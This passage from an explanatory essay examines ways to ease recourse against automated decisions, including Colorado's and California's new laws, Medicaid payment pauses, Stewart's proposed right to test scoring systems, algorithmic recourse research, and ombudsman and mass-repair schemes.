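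Someone still has to decide each complaint drafted by software, and the Irish data protection authority already receives invalid complaints that people wrote with AI. A tool that directs people to the right office with the right facts could reduce the number of such complaints, so the accuracy of its suggestions matters more than how many people visit it.

Since March 2022, Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people, and witnesses, have been able to report racism anonymously through the charity's other tool, Call It Out. Indigenous researchers control and analyse the reports. There were 497 in the first year and 453 in the next annual report. The researchers have used the reports as evidence to a parliamentary inquiry, and in September 2026 the federal government promised up to A$2 million over two years. A register like this can reveal a pattern that no single complainant can see, but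 it provides no redress to the person who makes a report. Because people choose whether to report, the totals can't show how common racism is or whether it is rising.

### Software that reads government files

Other researchers are designing a tool for lawyers. Welfare lawyers in Australia start many cases by asking Centrelink, the benefits service, for the client's file. The file is a single document of several hundred pages, full of screenshots and internal abbreviations, which lawyers call "the brick". Lawyers have to work out from it what officials decided and why. ADM+S's *Designing Automated Tools to Support Welfare Rights Advocacy* describes the Australian research centre's project to build software that extracts this history. Terry Carney, the former tribunal member who ruled against Robodebt, is one of the investigators, and Services Australia, which runs Centrelink, is a partner.

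This seems a more promising use of software than a public complaints tool, because a trained person checks the result before it affects the client. But in the example of the £1,000 debt, getting the lender's records took only four of the lawyer's 15 hours. If a tool halved that time, the lawyer could take on about 15% more cases, which would help but not make up for the lawyers who have left. The researchers plan to study how the tool affects the work of legal services. ADM+S lists the project as active and gives no figures yet for time saved or for errors in reading the files. A client could lose the case because of a missed line, so lawyers will have to keep checking the original file until somebody has measured how often the software misses something.

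## Which changes to recourse would take the burden off the person harmed?

A lawyer or a complaints tool makes a challenge easier, but the person harmed still has to start it. Other proposals would move some of the work to the organisation that made the decision. The table compares six of these proposals across the steps of a challenge.

| Change | Step it removes or eases | Where it exists | What the person still has to do |
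|---|---|---|---|
| Notice with reasons | Noticing the harm and finding out who caused it | Colorado, from January 2027 | Decide to object, then prove the mistake |
| Review by someone who can overturn the result | Getting a first correction without a lawyer | California workplaces, from July 2027 | Challenge a reviewer who agrees with the software |
| Pause on cuts and debt collection | Surviving the wait | Medicaid in the United States | Appeal in time, and perhaps repay |
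| Shifted burden of proof | Proving the case | EU discrimination law | Show facts that suggest a wrong |
| Ombudsman with binding powers | Finding help, paying for it and enforcing the result | British financial services | Complain to the company first |
| Repair of every case without a claim | All of them | Robodebt refunds in Australia | Nothing, if the records are right |

In the invented example of 1,000 people with little money whom software wrongly refused a benefit, 70 reached a result. If a clear notice meant that everyone noticed the mistake and 80% recognised it as a legal wrong, 160 would reach one. If an ombudsman also took every case, so that nobody had to find an adviser, the number would rise to 400. If a pause on cuts also raised persistence from 50% to 80%, it would rise to 640. These rates are generous guesses, and 360 people would still get nothing. If the agency instead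 found 90% of the cases in its own records and corrected those, 900 people would get a result.

### Notice and human review

Colorado will soon try combining notice with human review. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), a law signed in May will cover important automated decisions about consumers from 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it. Companies must tell people beforehand that they use such software and send them information within 30 days of an unfavourable outcome. In some circumstances they must also let people correct their data and have a human review the result. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) adds that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, that companies may get 60 days to fix a breach first, and that nobody gains a new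 right to sue. Under this law, a tenant who receives an empty explanation can report it but must rely on the attorney general to act.

California's new workplace law puts less of the burden on the person affected. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) reports that from July 2027 employers may not discipline or fire someone based on software alone. If they rely primarily on software, a human must corroborate its output before anyone acts, and the worker does not have to request this. It is unclear whether the human check will add anything. A lawyer for Amazon wrote in 2018 that its system generated warnings and dismissals "without input from supervisors", and the company responded to the resulting criticism by saying that supervisors could override the system. Under the new law a supervisor must actively agree, but may do so by looking at the same productivity figures the software used.

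Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone, and Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces an €825 million fine on Uber to such decisions. A rule like this can encourage companies to add a human reviewer in name only. According to the law firm ZwillGen, Colorado's law, unlike California's privacy rules, does not automatically exempt decisions that a human reviews.

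Review works when the reviewer has different evidence from the automated system and the power to use it. Idaho's staff raised most of the care budgets they reviewed by hand. A reviewer who saw only a Robodebt recipient's annual income and the averaging rule would have approved every debt. One way to tell these two kinds of review apart is to make reviewers write down what they considered. In a comment that appears in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, asked Colorado to require this.

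*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes fixed timelines for impartial review, a duty to respond to substantial points, and a public register of appeals, their outcomes and the resulting rule changes. The register might help most, since Robodebt recipients could not find out when others had won at the tribunal.

### Pausing cuts and debt collection

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) the US Supreme Court held that a state must give welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their payments. Medicaid follows the same principle. If someone appeals before a cut takes effect, the state generally has to continue their care until it decides the appeal, though it may recover the cost if the person loses. Idaho's court order and Michigan's promise not to collect disputed debts gave similar protection, but each covered one group of people and came after years of harm or litigation.

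The cost of the pause depends on how many appeals succeed. If 1,000 people appeal over a £400 monthly benefit and wait seven months, as in the earlier case, paying all of them during the wait costs £2.8 million. If 60% win, as in the British benefits tribunal in early 2025, £1.68 million of this was due to the winners anyway, and £1.12 million goes to people who lose. Without the pause, the 600 winners each go without £2,800 they are owed during the seven-month wait.

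If payments continued during an appeal, more people with weak cases would probably appeal. The agency would also have a new reason to decide quickly, because the agency rather than the claimant would bear the cost of each month of delay. That pressure is missing in the Dutch childcare benefits cases.

Pausing a benefit cut is risky for poor claimants, because someone who loses after seven months may owe £2,800 more than before. The agency should therefore explain the risk and recover any overpayment slowly. Pausing collection of a disputed debt is simpler, because the person receives no extra money and the agency can still collect later if it was right.

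### A right to test the system

Shifting the burden of proof makes the organisation show that its decision was sound, but the person harmed usually has to present some evidence first. In EU discrimination law, they must present facts that suggest discrimination, as Robin Pocornie had to in a complaint about exam software. People who have only a score rarely have such facts, and Stewart proposes letting them produce their own.

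If a system played a material part in rejecting someone, that person could ask within 30 days to test it. They could submit up to 50 altered versions of their application and see each one's score, the uncertainty around that score and its rank among other applicants, but not the model's workings. The organisation would have to run these tests on the version of the system used in the decision. If it had not kept that version, the presumption would favour the applicant.

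Stewart's example is Maria, a 58-year-old engineer whom hiring software rejects with a score of 0.42. Applicants need 0.60 (here, unlike in the loan example, a high score is good). She changes one thing at a time:

| What Maria changes | New score | Passes 0.60? |
|---|---|---|
| Graduation year, from 1991 to 2011 | 0.71 | Yes |
| Name, from Maria Gonzalez to Michael Gordon | 0.58 | No |
| Experience, from "25 years enterprise" to "extensive full-stack" | 0.64 | Yes |
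| Technologies, from "J2EE, SOAP" to "Spring Boot, REST" | 0.69 | Yes |

Changing the graduation year adds 0.29 and reverses the result, so Maria can show that the software would have passed her had she seemed twenty years younger. She doesn't need to know how the model weighs anything. This evidence gives her a ground for appeal but is not a finding of discrimination, and the employer must then justify the difference. If the employer can only answer that it trained the model on old data and does not know why the difference exists, she wins the appeal.

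The other rows are less persuasive than they look. The new name leaves her below the threshold, although Stewart would also allow an appeal if a change moved her rank by more than 15 percentile points. The last row changes her skills as well as her wording, because Spring Boot and J2EE are different technologies, and an employer may reasonably want only one of them. An employer could object even to the changed graduation year, on the grounds that no one who graduated in 2011 has 25 years of experience.

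Stewart estimates that a standard set of 10 to 15 queries would check for race, gender, age and disability, which leaves at least 35 of the 50 allowed for a person's own suspicions. Testing combinations of characteristics would use up the allowance faster. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, imagine a model that rejects a woman who is not white and would still reject her if she were white, or if she were a man, but would accept her if she were both. Testing every combination of five such characteristics, with one alternative for each, takes 31 queries, and testing six takes 63. Stewart's appendix also caps each person at ten queries a month across all applications. At that rate, 50 queries would take five months, much longer than the promised days or weeks.

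Testing is also a poor way to find an error in someone's data. Huang and Grote describe a bank that rejects a mortgage applicant because its figure for her debt is outdated. She would have to guess which input to vary, while the bank could show her the record and ask if it was right. The borrower with the score of 0.73 would also need to see the file before a test was useful.

In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) propose similar limited access and argue that the GDPR may already provide for it. They also want the organisation to reveal how much its decision depended on the choice of model. Developers can usually train many models that are equally accurate but disagree about individuals. If 40 of 100 such models would have approved a loan and 60 would have refused it, there is at least a 40% chance that the lender's model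 judged the applicant wrongly, unless the lender has a good reason to prefer that model. An applicant could not produce this evidence alone. Third, they want people to be allowed to submit facts the model never considered, such as a student's dated drafts in reply to a cheating accusation.

No jurisdiction appears to grant a right like Stewart's yet. The closest precedent is American fair housing testing, which dates from 1968. Trained testers from civil rights groups, not the home seekers themselves, submit paired applications that differ only in, say, race. Stewart accepts that most people would need such help, and Huang and Grote suggest case workers who know the system and earlier disputes. An organisation could also run the standard tests on every rejection and put the results in the rejection letter, which would remove another step for the applicant.

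### Why algorithmic recourse solves a different problem

Computer scientists use "algorithmic recourse" in a narrower sense than lawyers use "recourse". They mean the cheapest change to a person's features, such as income, debts or years in a job, that would flip the decision. Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden*, define it in this way:

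x* = argmin δ((x, s), x′), subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

Here x stands for the person's current features, s for characteristics such as race or age, and x′ for an alternative set of features. The model's decision is f, and δ measures the burden on this person of changing from x to x′. The formula picks the least burdensome x′ that the model would accept.

For the customer whom the lender refused with a score of 0.73, removing the recent loan application would leave the score above the limit of 0.60, but removing one missed payment would lower it to 0.58. The advice is therefore to have one fewer missed payment, which in Britain can mean waiting up to six years for it to drop off the file. This is useful to someone who really missed three payments, but two of this customer's recorded missed payments belong to somebody else, and correcting the file would remove them at once.

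The advice describes the model accurately but fails this customer because, as Huang and Grote explain, recourse is about the next decision, while a challenge disputes the last one. Recourse assumes the refusal was sound. Because it must also recommend something the person can do, a sensible program will leave out age, sex and race, the features that matter most in a discrimination case. Maria would be told that she needs another certificate and would never learn about the graduation year.

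If a lender refuses one applicant and says it would have accepted a nearly identical one, this odd recommendation may suggest that one of the two decisions is wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues show that it does not establish which.

Recourse can also demand more work from some groups than others. Barrainkua and colleagues point out that this can happen even when refused people in each group need the same amount of work to qualify. If refused applicants in two groups each need 10 hours of work, and the lender refuses 20% of one group and 60% of the other, the average member of the first group bears 2 hours and the average member of the second bears 6. The researchers then count only refused people who would have repaid, because these people have to work to make up for the lender's error.

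Several recent experiments find gaps between groups, but most are small or depend on assumptions. *Optimal Recourse Summaries via Bi-Objective Decision Tree Learning* (2026) compared 4,142 sets of recommendations and found that women got worse ones than men overall. The gap in the effort required was 0.023, and a larger part of the disadvantage, 0.070, came from recommendations that did not work. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) used partly synthetic loan data in which the researchers assigned easier options to 90% of white people and 5% of others. Non-white women then got advice that was less plausible and took more effort to follow. This shows how ignoring people's real options could hide unfairness, but the experiment did not measure how often that happens.

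Making decisions fairer does not necessarily make the advice on how to reverse them fairer. Cavus and Yardimci (2026), in *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?*, tested this with 3,357 recommendations on five standard datasets, four about credit and one about income. One common correction gives under-represented outcomes more weight in training. In a Taiwanese credit dataset, it raised women's approval rate, among applicants who deserved approval, from 73% to 91% of men's. But across the datasets, it raised the average extra change required of disadvantaged groups from 0.0076 to 0.0121, on a scale from 0 to 1. The method of finding recommendations mattered more than the type of model. Copying the nearest accepted applicant left disadvantaged groups with the largest gaps, while a broader search for small changes brought the gaps close to zero. A lender could therefore narrow the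 gap by replacing its advice software without changing its lending model.

### Gaming, trade secrets and cost

Stewart disputes the usual objection that letting people test a system will teach them to cheat it, arguing that 50 queries cover less than 1% of the possible inputs in a typical system and that half a century of fair housing testing has not produced the predicted abuse. Queries also don't change the real application, so a borrower who learns that a higher income would help still has to prove that income to the lender.

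More troublingly, Huang and Grote point out that well-placed people are better at exploiting such knowledge, which could widen inequality. One answer is to make genuine improvement cheaper than faking it. *To Give or Not to Give?* (2025) models applicants who choose to improve if doing so, after any subsidy, costs no more than faking. A full subsidy closes the gap between groups because everyone then chooses to improve. A partial subsidy might widen the gap first, if it is enough for one group but too little for the other.

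The objection is strongest for fraud detection, where some of the people who ask for access will be fraudsters. Stewart would let only licensed representatives test such systems. Many benefit claimants' disputes begin with a fraud score, and Stewart's list of areas for full access does not mention public benefits. Claimants would therefore probably need a representative to get access, and legal aid is in short supply.

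Organisations could cheat by making the test version of a system behave better than the real one, as some carmakers did in emissions tests. Stewart suggests unannounced audits and penalties. For this, regulators would need technical staff, whom many data protection authorities lack.

Letting people test a model reveals less of a trade secret than disclosing its formula would. But Huang and Grote acknowledge that an outsider who gets enough answers can reconstruct the model or infer other people's data. The limit on queries therefore protects both the company and the public. Freiesleben and colleagues ask whether an organisation that cannot support challenges should automate the decision at all.

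Stewart notes that American borrowers file about 8 million credit report disputes a year, one for every 25 people with credit, and that each costs $5 to $10 to handle. That rate understates how many refused people would ask for a test, because most of those borrowers have not been refused. If a lender refused 100,000 people and 30% of them asked for a test, the tests would cost $300,000 at $10 each, or $3 per refusal. The lender could afford even five times that price, but a small council might not be able to, and would then need a shared service.

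### An ombudsman with binding powers

Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service settles disputes between customers and financial companies. The companies fund the service, and it is free for customers. If the customer accepts the ombudsman's decision, it binds the company. The customer in the earlier example, from whom a lender wrongly demanded £1,000, could complain to the lender and then go to the ombudsman, without risking the £2,275 that losing in court would add to the debt. The ombudsman can also ask the lender for its records, so the customer doesn't have to argue about disclosure.

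Most people in the best-documented cases have no comparable service. The service does not cover tenant screening scores or benefit decisions. The ombudsman who handles complaints about British government departments can only recommend a remedy. In December 2024 ministers refused to pay the compensation the ombudsman had recommended for women the state had not properly told about a rise in their pension age.

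If the ombudsman's decisions were binding, officials who disagreed with one would have to go to court, instead of claimants. The objection is that an unelected official could then commit large sums of public money. Capping individual awards and leaving larger schemes to parliament would address most of this concern. A company bound by a decision on one complaint could still cancel that customer's debt and collect similar false debts from other customers, unless the ombudsman could also order it to check similar cases.

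### Repair without a claim

Governments have sometimes corrected everyone's case at once, as Britain did with the 2020 exam grades and Australia did with the Robodebt refunds. Officials in both countries had a list of the people affected and a figure they could use instead. But they acted only after public pressure or a court case, so some people still had to carry the burden for the rest.

A law could instead require an agency that loses on a general point, or finds a fault itself, to search its records and correct every affected case within a fixed time. Someone outside the agency would have to check that it did. Pi and colleagues advise campaigners to treat carrying out a promised change as a separate stage that needs continued pressure, because a formal win may change little in practice.

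When this kind of repair consists of refunds and corrected records, it seldom benefits people who were not harmed, because the agency only returns what it had no right to keep. The exam grades were an exception, because some pupils received better grades than they would have earned in an exam.

Compensation is harder. Suppose a faulty rule affected 10,000 people and harmed 8,000 of them. Paying everyone £1,000 would give £2 million to people who lost nothing. If people have to claim, and the same share respond as in Robodebt's second settlement (34.4%), about 2,750 of those harmed would be paid and 5,250 would not. The agency could instead check every file itself. At £150 a file, that would cost £1.5 million, which is also what the 2,000 unharmed people would receive if everyone were paid £750. Paying everyone is therefore cheaper for sums below £750, and checking is cheaper for larger sums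 if the records show who lost money. The Dutch payments were far above £750, but the Dutch agency could not find its records.
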